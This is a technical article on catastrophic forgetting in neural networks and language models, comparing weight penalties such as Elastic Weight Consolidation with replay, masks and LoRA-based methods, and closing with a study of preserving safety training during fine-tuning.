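In the class-incremental version of split MNIST, weight penalties did no better than plain training. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) reports that they did somewhat better on permuted MNIST, where ten shuffles of the pixels give 100 possible answers. The penalties preserved some earlier learning, since a network that remembered only the last shuffle would score about 10 per cent, but they still scored more than 60 percentage points below joint training.

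To see why, suppose a network has learned to tell 0 from 1 and is now learning 2 and 3. In these experiments, the softmax covers only the classes seen so far, so the first task's loss compares only the outputs for 0 and 1. If an image of a 0 gives outputs of 4 and 0, its loss is 0.02. Training on 2s and 3s might raise the outputs for those digits to 6 and 5 on the same image. The network now classifies the image as a 2, but the first task's loss is still 0.02 because it does not include the new outputs. Even a penalty that matched this loss exactly would not increase as a result of this mistake.

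The second task's loss compares all four outputs, but only on images of 2s and 3s. Since 0 and 1 are never the right answers for these images, training lowers both outputs. Lowering them by the same amount doesn't change the first task's loss, because the softmax depends only on the differences between outputs. Neither loss penalizes the network for giving 2 a higher output than 0 on an image of a 0.

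Including all ten outputs from the start would not solve the problem. The network could learn the first task by keeping the output for 2 low on every image, without learning what distinguishes a 0 from a 2. The penalty approximates the first task's loss only near that solution, and learning to recognise 2s moves the network away from it.

A penalty can still preserve enough for the network to recognise some old classes, as Liu and Chang's results with reversed logits show. But the penalty contains no images, so it cannot teach the network to distinguish 0s from 2s. Replay can, because it trains the network on both digits together.

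The gap also appears on images other than digits. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* compared the two settings on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 sequence that Zenke and colleagues had used. With each penalty, average accuracy was more than 30 points lower when the network had to choose among all the classes. However, half of the images belonged to the first task, which made the methods harder to tune.

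### How often the harder setting arises

Defenders of the penalties can reply that many applications do not require the network to infer the task. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a system may be told the task or know it from context or obvious differences between the inputs. Someone who learns the piano and then the violin always knows which instrument they are playing. "Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios" adds that real applications often involve new examples of familiar classes, such as the same objects in different lighting, or a mixture of new examples and new classes. But it also describes class-incremental learning as common in nature, since a child who sees a new object must distinguish it from all the familiar ones.

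Easier settings do not always favour the penalties. When the task is known, the alternatives include separate networks and masks, which forget nothing. When new data contain new examples of familiar classes, the problem is domain-incremental, and the penalties' results vary. In that setting, both penalties scored about 95 per cent on permuted MNIST but only 64 to 65 per cent on split MNIST, where plain training scored 59. Generative replay scored 97 per cent on both.

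## What changes in a large transformer

Most of the evidence so far comes from image networks with at most a few tens of millions of weights. The language models that people fine-tune have billions, and their first task is pretraining. Five differences could stop the methods from carrying over. Limited memory, missing pretraining data and unclear task boundaries make the methods hard to use. The other two, symmetries in attention and errors spread over billions of weights, might make a penalty protect old skills poorly even with unlimited memory and every old example.

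### Memory

A weight stored at 16 bits takes two bytes, so 7 billion weights take 14 GB. Elastic Weight Consolidation also needs the anchor and the Fisher scores, each as large as the model, which brings the total to 42 GB. Zheng and colleagues give this tripling as a reason the method is hard to apply to pretrained models.

| Stored for a model of 7 billion weights | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 14 |
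| Weights, anchor and Fisher scores | 42 |
| Weights and the four extra numbers of Synaptic Intelligence | 70 |
| One uncompressed mask | 0.875 |
| One LoRA module | 0.008 |

The LoRA figure is calculated for rank-8 updates to only the query and value matrices in a 32-layer model whose attention matrices are 4,096 numbers wide.

The penalty adds a third to the memory needed for full fine-tuning with Adam. For a model with 14 GB of weights, Adam training also stores a gradient for each weight (14 GB) and two running averages (56 GB at 32 bits), for a total of 84 GB. The anchor and scores raise that to 112 GB. Anyone with the hardware to fine-tune every weight can probably add the penalty too. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied the penalty to all the weights of a 2-billion-parameter language model on eight H100 graphics processors.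 Training took about four hours for each penalty strength.

The extra 28 GB is a bigger obstacle for people who use LoRA because they lack the memory for full fine-tuning. But LoRA needs scores only for the matrices it adapts. In the example above, these are the query and value matrices, which contain about 1.1 billion weights, so their scores take 2.1 GB. The original matrices stay frozen and can serve as the anchor, since the LoRA update is itself the distance moved. Zheng and colleagues build their method on this idea, but they measured 6 GB of extra memory while training an image transformer, so actual memory use can exceed the size of the stored numbers. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for correcting facts in language models, likewise computes scores only for the feed-forward matrices it edits.

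Sixteen masks take up the same 14 GB as one copy of the model, but an uncompressed mask is still about 100 times the size of the LoRA module in the table. If a mask keeps only 5 per cent of the weights, ideal compression would shrink it to about 0.25 GB, which is still 30 times the size of the module. Learning a mask uses about as much memory as full fine-tuning, because it requires a score for every weight, along with the scores' gradients and Adam averages. Supermasks in Superposition can also save storage by regenerating its random weights from a seed, which isn't possible with pretrained weights.

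### Pretraining as the old task

Fisher scores are averages over the old task's inputs. For a language model, those inputs are the pretraining text, which is often enormous, proprietary or unavailable (Marek, Cho and colleagues, *Forgetting in Language Models*, 2026). The problem is worse for Synaptic Intelligence, because only the model's developer could have recorded its scores during pretraining.

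Users of Elastic Weight Consolidation can compute importance scores from a proxy dataset instead. Šliogeris and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 academic questions in 57 subjects. *FisherEdit* follows their example with 1,000 MMLU questions. A weight that matters a great deal for writing French verse might hardly matter for answering exam questions in English. It would then get a low score, so fine-tuning could change it with little penalty and make the model worse at French verse. Šliogeris and colleagues concede that their choice of MMLU "asks for a theoretical justification".

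Companies often release models without their pretraining data. Proxy scores, which are estimated from other text, may protect the wrong weights, but this is a conjecture and the evidence on it is indirect. In *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models*, Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues (2024) estimated Fisher scores for BERT, an early language model, from a collection of Wikipedia text about 4 per cent the size of its pretraining data. They then repeated the estimate with small samples of that collection. For the top 5 per cent of weights, scores from a 1 per cent sample had an average correlation of 0.92 with scores from the whole collection. With a 0.1 per cent sample, the correlation was 0.76 for those weights and 0.29 for the top 0.25 per cent. A modest amount of text can therefore give stable scores. But the samples and the collection were both Wikipedia text,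 so the experiment cannot show whether the scores match those from BERT's full pretraining data, which also included books.

A language model can generate text resembling its own training data, which offers a way around the problem. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, only the start-of-text marker, its outputs included the title of a medical trial, a history of Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program. The Fisher information is defined as an average over the model's own answers, so such text could supply both the inputs and the answers needed to estimate it.

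The same text also makes replay possible, which weakens the case for using a penalty. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter transformer on general web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematics with an extra loss that kept its predictions on old text close to those it made before fine-tuning. This nearly eliminated forgetting, and generated text worked as well as real pretraining data. LoRA without replay learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

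Another of their experiments suggests that proxy data can be good enough, depending on how the method uses it. They taught the Llama model Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and replayed another model's pretraining data in place of Llama's own. Training Llama to predict that text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Penalising changes in Llama's predictions on the same text, measured by KL divergence, almost completely prevented forgetting. Fisher scores approximate this KL divergence for small weight changes, so they may also work with proxy data.

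*Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces the Fisher scores with the squared-gradient averages that optimisers such as Adam already keep. If developers released those averages along with a model's weights, users would not need pretraining data to compute scores. In tests on split MNIST, permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-100, this substitute worked much better than giving every weight the same importance. The largest network tested had about 2.1 million weights, so it is unknown whether the substitute works for a language model.

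### Weights that move while attention stays the same

An attention head compares two tokens, x and y, through the number (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y), where W_Q is the query matrix and W_K the key matrix. Let G be any invertible matrix. Replacing W_Q with GW_Q and W_K with (Gᵀ)⁻¹W_K gives

(GW_Q x)ᵀ(Gᵀ)⁻¹W_K y = (W_Q x)ᵀGᵀ(Gᵀ)⁻¹W_K y = (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y)

The weights have changed but every attention score is the same, which matters for a penalty on distance. In a small example, both matrices start as the identity, G has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the tokens are x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1).

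| | Rows of W_Q | Rows of W_K | Attention score | Squared distance from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Matching change to both matrices | (1, 1), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (−1, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| One query weight set to zero | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The harmless change moves the weights further than the harmful one. Harmless changes can be arbitrarily large, because multiplying W_Q by 1,000 and dividing W_K by 1,000 also leaves every attention score unchanged.

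Weighting the distance by Fisher scores does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a query weight a and a key weight b are anchored at 1, and task A's loss is ½(ab − 1)². The curvature for each weight is 1, so the diagonal penalty is ½[(a − 1)² + (b − 1)²]. Moving to (2, ½) does no damage because the product stays at 1, but the penalty is 0.625. Moving to (½, ½) raises the loss by 0.28, but the penalty is only 0.25. The full Fisher matrix would help because it includes the interaction between a and b, but it still gives the harmless move a penalty of 0.125. The harmless path is a curve, so this penalty is nearly zero only for small steps along it.

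#### Position encodings and normalisation

A model's design determines how much of this freedom it has. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of encoding token position in a transformer. The original transformer adds a position signal to the input, which leaves the symmetry intact. Most recent language models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on position. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_K, so G cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation.

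The G in the example fails this test because, at a relative rotation of 90 degrees, the original matrices give a score of 5 and the changed ones give 12. Uniform scaling still passes. Tran and colleagues prove that the only transformations that pass are those that rotate and scale pairs of coordinates. For a head with 128 coordinates, this cuts the number of independent ways to change the query and key matrices from 16,384 to 128. Rotary encodings don't affect the value and output matrices, so that pair keeps its full symmetry.

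Other design choices also affect the symmetry. In some models, several query heads share one key head, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that the whole group must then use the same scaling factor. Normalising the queries and keys also changes the symmetry, though normalising the data that flows between layers does not. In the usual version, which *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) sets out, the model divides each query and key by its root-mean-square size before comparing them. Scaling W_Q alone then has almost no effect on the scores. But the G in the example no longer preserves the scores, even without rotary encodings, because it lengthens some queries more than others.

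#### What the symmetry does to importance scores

Scaling W_Q by c and W_K by 1/c divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that suitable scalings can put a model's attention heads in any order by gradient size without changing the function the model computes. In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling typically replaced two of the top three heads in this ranking.

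Kim then switched off the 15 per cent of heads with the smallest gradients in two versions of one sentiment classifier. The versions had made identical predictions before pruning, but 4 of the 22 heads removed differed between them. One pruned model was 94.8 per cent accurate and the other 50.9 per cent, about the same as guessing. Gradient size can therefore be an unreliable way to choose a subnetwork.

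Elastic Weight Consolidation is less sensitive to rescaling than these results suggest. Scaling a weight by c divides its Fisher score by c², but it also multiplies the squared distance for the equivalent change by c², so the penalty stays the same. Synaptic Intelligence's penalty does change if, as Benzing found, its scores behave like the square root of the Fisher score. Multiplying the query weights by 4 and dividing the key weights by 4 would then make the penalty four times as strong for the query weights and a quarter as strong for the key weights.

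The penalties work on small networks that have a similar symmetry, which is another reason to doubt that the symmetry does much harm. In a network whose hidden units set negative values to zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. In attention, coordinates can be mixed as well as scaled without changing the output. A further reason is that task B's loss has the same symmetry as task A's, so its gradient has no component along the directions that leave the output unchanged, and small steps of plain gradient descent hardly move the weights in those directions. Adam can move them in those directions because it adjusts each weight's step separately.

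Published models also appear to be close to balanced. Kim examined eight, and equalising the sizes of their paired matrices required scaling factors between 0.84 and 1.08. The symmetry has been proved and its effect on gradient rankings has been measured, but the claim that it makes weight penalties fail in large transformers is still a conjecture.

### Small errors over billions of weights

*Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) compares the layers of language models by their Fisher scores. It also keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, because the full matrix for 7 billion weights would take up about 98 million terabytes.

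Negligible errors in the penalty on each weight could add up to a large error across billions of weights. Suppose the penalty understates the damage from moving each weight by a billionth of a nat, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. Over 7 billion weights, the total shortfall is 7 nats, enough to ruin a language model. If the errors are instead independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they nearly all cancel, and the typical total is about 0.00008 nats. The errors are therefore dangerous when they have the same sign, as they do when many weights act through their sum.

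#### How much the weights interact

Interactions between weights are large in language models. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured the curvature of the loss in models with up to 100 billion weights, without storing the matrix. They shifted all the weights slightly in one direction, then in the opposite direction, and compared the gradients:

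Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Here v is the direction and ε is a small step. This gives the effect of the full matrix H on v using about as much computation as two gradient calculations. They compared the result with a block-diagonal approximation, which ignores interactions between blocks of weights such as layers. Even in mid-sized language models, the approximation's error was about as large as the quantity being approximated, and its result often pointed in the wrong direction.

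A diagonal approximation leaves out even more of the interactions between weights. But Granziol and Juarev measured curvature, which can differ from the Fisher information when predictions are imperfect, and they did not test whether leaving out these interactions causes forgetting.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reviews evidence that neural networks generally have a few directions of high curvature and a great many in which the loss is almost flat. The flat directions should leave plenty of room to learn new tasks, though a diagonal penalty may miss those that combine many weights.

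#### How concentrated the scores are

*Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) measured diagonal Fisher scores in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, using the model's own responses to mathematics problems. The average score over all the weights was 22.19 millionths, but leaving out the top 0.05 per cent lowered it to 4.48 millionths. These averages imply that the top 0.05 per cent of weights held about 80 per cent of the total score.

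| Highest-scoring weights | Share of the total Fisher score (%) |
|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 80 |
| Top 0.5% | 86 |
| Top 1% | 88 |
| Top 5% | 92 |

The top 0.05 per cent of weights, about 850,000, have an average score about 8,000 times that of the rest. Sharma and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in three older models, BERT, GPT-2 and T5. In BERT, disturbing the top 0.25 per cent of weights distorted the loss about as much as disturbing the top 40 per cent.

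Because the scores are so uneven, storing only the highest ones would save nearly all the memory, but no penalty would then limit how far the other weights move, and those weights still account for a fifth of the total score. If they moved ten times as far as the protected weights, the damage predicted from the scores would be 25 times as large for them as for the protected weights.

The concentration also creates a problem for plasticity. Zhang and colleagues prove that a weight's expected gradient is at most the square root of its Fisher score times a factor that depends on the training signal. Weights with low scores therefore tend to have small gradients. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, 47 per cent of the weights in the top 1 per cent by gradient were also in the top 1 per cent by Fisher score, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Training only the 0.1 per cent of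 weights with the highest Fisher scores produced 85 per cent of the improvement from training all the weights.

A penalty based on these scores would therefore restrain the weights responsible for most of the learning. The scores and the training both came from mathematics problems, and the conflict may be milder when the old and new tasks are less alike. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether high-scoring weights can be trained on a new skill without losing the old ones.

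The results are more encouraging about whether scores go out of date. After 1,000 training steps, between 71 and 74 per cent of the weights that started in the highest-scoring groups were still in those groups. A running total of old scores relies on the scores staying this stable, although longer training on very different text could change them more.

Researchers have measured both the concentration of scores and the failure of block-diagonal approximations, but the claim that small errors add up to serious forgetting is a conjecture. There are two good objections to it. First, if the scores are all too low by a similar factor, a higher penalty strength corrects for this. Second, LoRA limits how the weights can move. The module in the memory example has 4.2 million trainable numbers, fewer than the Atari network of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, although each number affects many entries of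 the weight matrix.

### Text without task boundaries

Both penalties update their scores and anchor when a task ends. Benchmarks make that moment obvious, but a company that keeps training a language model on recent documents, user conversations and code may have no such moment. Marek and colleagues observe that task boundaries for language models are "often weakly defined", and that forgetting can affect broad abilities as well as accuracy on a particular task. Their observation describes how people use the models, and it is a conjecture that unclear boundaries make the penalties work worse.

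Simple changes can reduce this problem. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) trains simulated robots with a version of Elastic Weight Consolidation that recomputes the Fisher scores every 10,000 steps, whether or not the task has changed. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) applies similar penalties while a model reads a long input. It updates the scores after each chunk and moves the anchor as the model reads, and one variant uses scores like those of Synaptic Intelligence. Both systems show that the penalties can run on a schedule, though neither is a language model trained on a changing stream of text.

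Many uses of the penalties also have one clear boundary, between pretraining and fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes a model only once needs just the scores and anchor from before fine-tuning. Language models also choose the next token from the same vocabulary whatever the task, so a penalised model can answer at test time without a task label. This is closer to domain-incremental than to class-incremental learning.

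Masks depend on task boundaries more heavily than weight penalties do, because the program must also choose a mask for each input. A user might ask a model to translate a contract and check the sums in it. If translation and arithmetic have separate masks, neither is right for the whole request. Inferring the task from the model's confidence is already unreliable for images, and a request that combines two tasks has no single correct task to infer.

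### Whether larger models forget less

If large models already forget little, a method that is hard to use on them may also be less necessary. Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger pretrained models forget less. Later tests have produced conflicting results, partly because they hold different factors constant.

Several comparisons support the claim that larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that fine-tuning could erase up to 80 per cent of the progress small models had made in pretraining, while larger models kept more. Mixing as little as 1 per cent pretraining data into the fine-tuning data helped limit the loss. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 showed much less forgetting of languages missing from the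 fine-tuning data than the 0.5-billion version, but more training data increased forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found only a marginal benefit from going from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models in that comparison had trained on small sets of reasoning examples, so there was little forgetting to reduce.

Other studies found no general benefit from larger size. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models of different sizes as they learned to answer science questions from worked examples. The larger models started with better general abilities, but reaching high accuracy on the new task substantially damaged the old abilities at every size. *CapTrack* (2026) grouped models from several families by size and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources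 correctly.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how much new text a model sees per parameter. Han and colleagues fine-tuned language models from the Pythia family on the same amount of text. Forgetting fell from 3.1 nats in the 160-million-parameter model to 0.1 in the 12-billion-parameter model. But the larger model has 75 times as many parameters, so it saw 1/75 as much text per parameter. When they trained the largest models for longer, forgetting increased, and they describe it as "deferred rather than absent". A test that gives every model the same amount of fine-tuning text can therefore make size look more protective than it is.

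Long pretraining can also leave a small model with little spare capacity, because a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, according to estimates that Marek and colleagues cite. They pretrained two 6-million-parameter models, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty on changes to their old predictions. The model with less pretraining improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the other could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

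To separate the effect of size from that of skill, Marek and colleagues also compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss. They fine-tuned each model to the same loss on the new data, and the larger models forgot less. The larger models had needed fewer tokens to reach that pretraining loss, so they probably had more unused capacity. Replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did.

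Large models benefit from spare capacity only if their developers leave some unused. Developers have trained some recent models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for a long time costs less to run than a large one. Such models have the most to gain from protection against forgetting, but when a model has little spare capacity, a penalty can only determine which knowledge it loses.

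## Tests of weight penalties on transformers

Several teams have trained transformers with weight penalties despite these difficulties. Some tried to protect what a model had learned in pretraining, while others protected only what it had learned in earlier rounds of fine-tuning. The second task is easier because the teams still had the earlier data when they computed the importance scores.

### Teaching Gemma2 Lithuanian

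Šliogeris and colleagues tried to protect what a model had learned in pretraining. They took the instruction-following version of Gemma2, a Google language model with 2 billion weights, and trained all of its weights to predict the next token in a tenth of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web pages. They repeated the training with λ set to 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹², then tested each model in English and Lithuanian on seven benchmarks covering academic subjects, school science, school mathematics, reading, common sense and popular misconceptions.

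Without the penalty, average accuracy dropped, often below its starting level. The model also lost mathematical ability, which the team attributes to the lack of mathematics in the Lithuanian pages. With the penalty, the model kept its English accuracy on all seven benchmarks and did better on the Lithuanian versions of all but two, which test reading and popular misconceptions.

The best value of λ remains uncertain. The model kept its mathematical ability when λ was above 10⁶. The team used a separate Lithuanian language model to score the fluency of the answers, and the scores were best when λ was below 10⁹. The most promising range is therefore between 10⁶ and 10⁹, but the team tested no values there. They also report that the model barely changed when λ was above 10¹¹. The nearest values they tested were 10⁹ and 10¹², so learning could have stopped anywhere between them.

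The Fisher scores came from the English version of MMLU, which was also one of the seven benchmarks. The other six are better evidence, but they also test short answers to set questions. The study did not test whether the model could still write English prose or code as well as before.

The team compared the penalty only with unpenalised training. Testing a uniform penalty would have shown whether the Fisher scores mattered or whether any penalty would have worked as well. A lower learning rate would also have been a useful control, since the team's rate of 0.0002 is high for training every weight of a pretrained model. A lower rate might have preserved much of the model's English without a penalty.

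### Penalising a LoRA update

A penalty on LoRA's update BA can use separate Fisher scores for the entries of B and A, or it can use scores for the entries of the full matrix and penalise their product. Zheng and colleagues prove that the two approaches generally give different penalties.

A single weight is enough to show why. In this case b and a are just numbers, and the update is ba. If they change by small amounts Δb and Δa, the update changes by about aΔb + bΔa. With F as the weight's Fisher score, the penalty on the product is

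½F(aΔb + bΔa)² = ½Fa²(Δb)² + ½Fb²(Δa)² + Fab(Δa)(Δb)

The gradient for b is the weight's gradient times a, so b's Fisher score is Fa². Likewise, a's score is Fb². Separate penalties on b and a therefore add up to the first two terms on the right and omit the last one, which depends on whether the two changes reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose F = 1 and both numbers start at 1.

| Change | New product | Penalty on the product | Separate penalties |
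|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 10% | 1.21 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| b rises by 10%, a falls by 10% | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.010 |

The separate penalties are the same in both rows, although the weight moves 21 times as far in the first. In a real LoRA module, each entry of the update is a sum of several such products, so separate scoring omits many more terms.

Zheng and colleagues call their method EWC-LoRA. For each task, it works as follows.

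1. Start a new LoRA module with B at zero, so that the update is zero.
2. Train B and A on the task's loss plus the penalty (λ/2) Σ F_ij (BA)_ij², which is zero for the first task.
3. Compute gradients for the full weight matrix on the task's data, then square and average them to get the task's scores.
4. Multiply the old scores by 0.9 and add the new ones.
5. Add BA to the frozen weights and discard the module and the data.

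The method uses the update itself as the distance the weights have moved, so it stores one set of weights and one set of scores no matter how many tasks the model learns. Methods that give each task its own module need more storage with every task.

EWC-LoRA accounts for the interaction between B and A, but it ignores interactions between weights because it keeps only the diagonal of the full matrix's Fisher information. It also applies no penalty during the first task unless the user supplies importance scores at the start. Tests of the method therefore measure how well it preserves earlier fine-tuning tasks, not what the model learned in pretraining.

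### EWC-LoRA on images and text

Zheng and colleagues ran their main experiments on a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image much as a language model treats tokens. The model had already learned to classify a large collection of photographs. They trained it on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes, tested it in the class-incremental setting, and averaged the results over five runs.

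In the table, stability is 100 minus the average percentage by which accuracy on a task has fallen from its peak. Plasticity is accuracy on a task just after the model learns it, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained on that task alone.

| | Final accuracy (%) | Stability | Plasticity | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.99 | 87.56 | 98.86 | 0 |
| Fixed scores, computed beforehand | 83.87 | 93.15 | 94.74 | 1 |
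| Separate scores for B and A | 86.41 | 94.23 | 96.47 | 4 |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.91 | 94.45 | 97.99 | 6 |

EWC-LoRA gained 4.9 points over training without a penalty and lost less than one point of plasticity. Using separate scores for B and A gained 3.4 points. Scoring their product instead added another 1.5, almost entirely through better plasticity, since the difference in stability was smaller than the variation between runs. This fits the one-weight example, in which separate penalties resist changes that cancel out. However, Zheng and colleagues report a search over λ only for EWC-LoRA. The scores for B and A are on a different scale, so the version with separate scores might do better with a different λ.

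The gain seems to require importance scores, because two simpler changes did not match it. A fixed uniform penalty raised stability to 92.26 but lowered plasticity to 94.63, and its final accuracy of 83.02 per cent was no better than with no penalty. However, the uniform penalty was at a disadvantage because it also restrained training on the first task. Shrinking the unpenalised LoRA module from rank 10 to rank 1 raised accuracy only to 83.72 per cent.

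The team repeated the test on three harder datasets. DomainNet has 345 classes in six visual styles, ImageNet-R has artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A has photographs that standard networks often misclassify. CL-LoRA, the strongest competing method on three of the four datasets, uses modules specific to each task.

| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | DomainNet, 5 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-A, 10 tasks |
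|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 82.99 | 69.79 | 64.87 | 40.01 |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.91 | 73.46 | 72.86 | 59.89 |
| CL-LoRA | 87.65 | 71.06 | 78.72 | 57.62 |
| Joint training | 92.82 | 76.84 | 81.69 | 65.01 |

The penalty closed about half the gap between plain LoRA and joint training on the first three datasets and about 80 per cent of it on ImageNet-A. It beat CL-LoRA on CIFAR-100 by too little to mean much and trailed it by almost 6 points on ImageNet-R. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the variety of artistic styles in ImageNet-R limits what a penalty can do. Plasticity on that dataset was 93.2 with the penalty and 99.6 without it.

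The 20-point gain on ImageNet-A is hard to reconcile with the team's other figures. Multiplying stability by plasticity gives a rough estimate of the share of single-task accuracy that a model keeps. On the other three datasets, adding the penalty raises this estimate by about as much as it raises accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the estimate is about 83 per cent both with and without the penalty, which implies almost equal final accuracies. At least one of the reported figures is probably wrong, most likely one for plain LoRA, so the results on the other datasets are a better guide.

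Zheng and colleagues tried values of λ from 10 to 10¹⁰ and used 10⁷ for all four datasets. They do not mention separate validation images, so test results may have influenced the choice, though a chance fit is less likely with one shared value than with a different value for each dataset. As in van de Ven's tests, the best λ depended on the version of the Fisher. On CIFAR-100, replacing the empirical Fisher with the exact one lowered the best λ to 10⁵ and raised accuracy slightly, to 88.3 per cent.

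They also varied how quickly the old scores decayed. CIFAR-100 accuracy was 88.2 per cent when each task's scores shrank to 30 per cent of their value with every new task, and 87.6 per cent when they did not shrink. It was still 86.6 per cent with no carry-over, when the penalty protected only the most recent solution. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest that keeping old scores for a long time matters less than having some recent ones. In a separate check, the accumulated scores resembled the first tasks' original scores less and less as training went on, although the ranking of weights by importance changed much less.

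The penalty lengthened training on a CIFAR-100 task only slightly, from 10 minutes 22 seconds to 10 minutes 31 seconds, but raised total memory use from about 18 GB to 24 GB.

Zheng and colleagues also tested two language models, T5-large and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each model learned four text-classification tasks one after another, in three orders. The tasks included sorting news articles by topic and judging product reviews. The main comparison method, O-LoRA, keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles to each other.

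| Average accuracy (%) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, O-LoRA | 75.69 | 74.92 | 74.40 | 75.01 |
| T5-large, EWC-LoRA | 78.01 | 76.85 | 74.30 | 76.39 |
| LLaMA, O-LoRA | 56.96 | 55.74 | 67.32 | 60.01 |
| LLaMA, EWC-LoRA | 61.17 | 60.47 | 67.61 | 63.08 |

EWC-LoRA did better in five of the six comparisons. But changing the order of the tasks moved its LLaMA score by up to 7 points, more than twice its average lead over O-LoRA on that model. The comparisons omit plain LoRA and joint training, so they do not show how much forgetting the penalty prevented or how much remained. The team also did not test the general abilities the models had before fine-tuning.

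### Preserving safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can undo this training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated this as catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as task A and a customer's data as task B. They first trained LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned it with rank-8 LoRA on mathematics problems, film reviews or Python code.

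They compared Elastic Weight Consolidation with methods that work in quite different ways:

- Learning without Forgetting, a form of distillation, penalises changes in the model's last internal layer on the customer's data.
- Dark Experience Replay stores safety prompts with the safe model's outputs and trains the new model to reproduce them.
- A-GEM checks each update against stored safety examples and removes any part that would raise the loss on them.
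- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it keeps whichever task's change was larger.

The replay and A-GEM runs used 250 or 500 stored safety examples, equal to 5 per cent of the customer's data. In the table, "harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, averaged over three test sets. Another language model judged the responses. "Score" is accuracy on the customer's task.

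| (%) | Maths: harmful | Maths: score | Reviews: harmful | Reviews: score | Code: harmful | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
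| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |

The weight penalty appears to have been too weak for mathematics and too strong for code. After mathematics training, the model learned almost as much as with plain fine-tuning but still answered 45 per cent of harmful requests. After code training, it answered far fewer harmful requests but solved only 14 of the 164 test problems, compared with 34 after plain fine-tuning. Using a single λ for all three tasks could produce this pattern. Alssum and colleagues give no value for λ and describe no search for one, so the penalty might have done better with tuning.

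They also do not say whether they penalised the two LoRA matrices separately or penalised their product, a choice that made a difference of 1.5 points in the CIFAR-100 test. Still, tuning would have to improve the results a lot to change the ranking. On code, a weaker penalty would probably raise the score but allow more harmful answers, while A-GEM gave almost no harmful answers and matched the score of plain fine-tuning.

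Replay and A-GEM had safety examples to learn from during fine-tuning and beat the weight penalty. Learning without Forgetting had no such examples and still did much better than the penalty on mathematics and code. It constrains the last layer's activity rather than the weights, which can move freely as long as that activity stays similar. The results were closer for MagMax, a merging method. It allowed far fewer harmful answers than the penalty after mathematics training and scored better on code, but the penalty was slightly ahead on film reviews.

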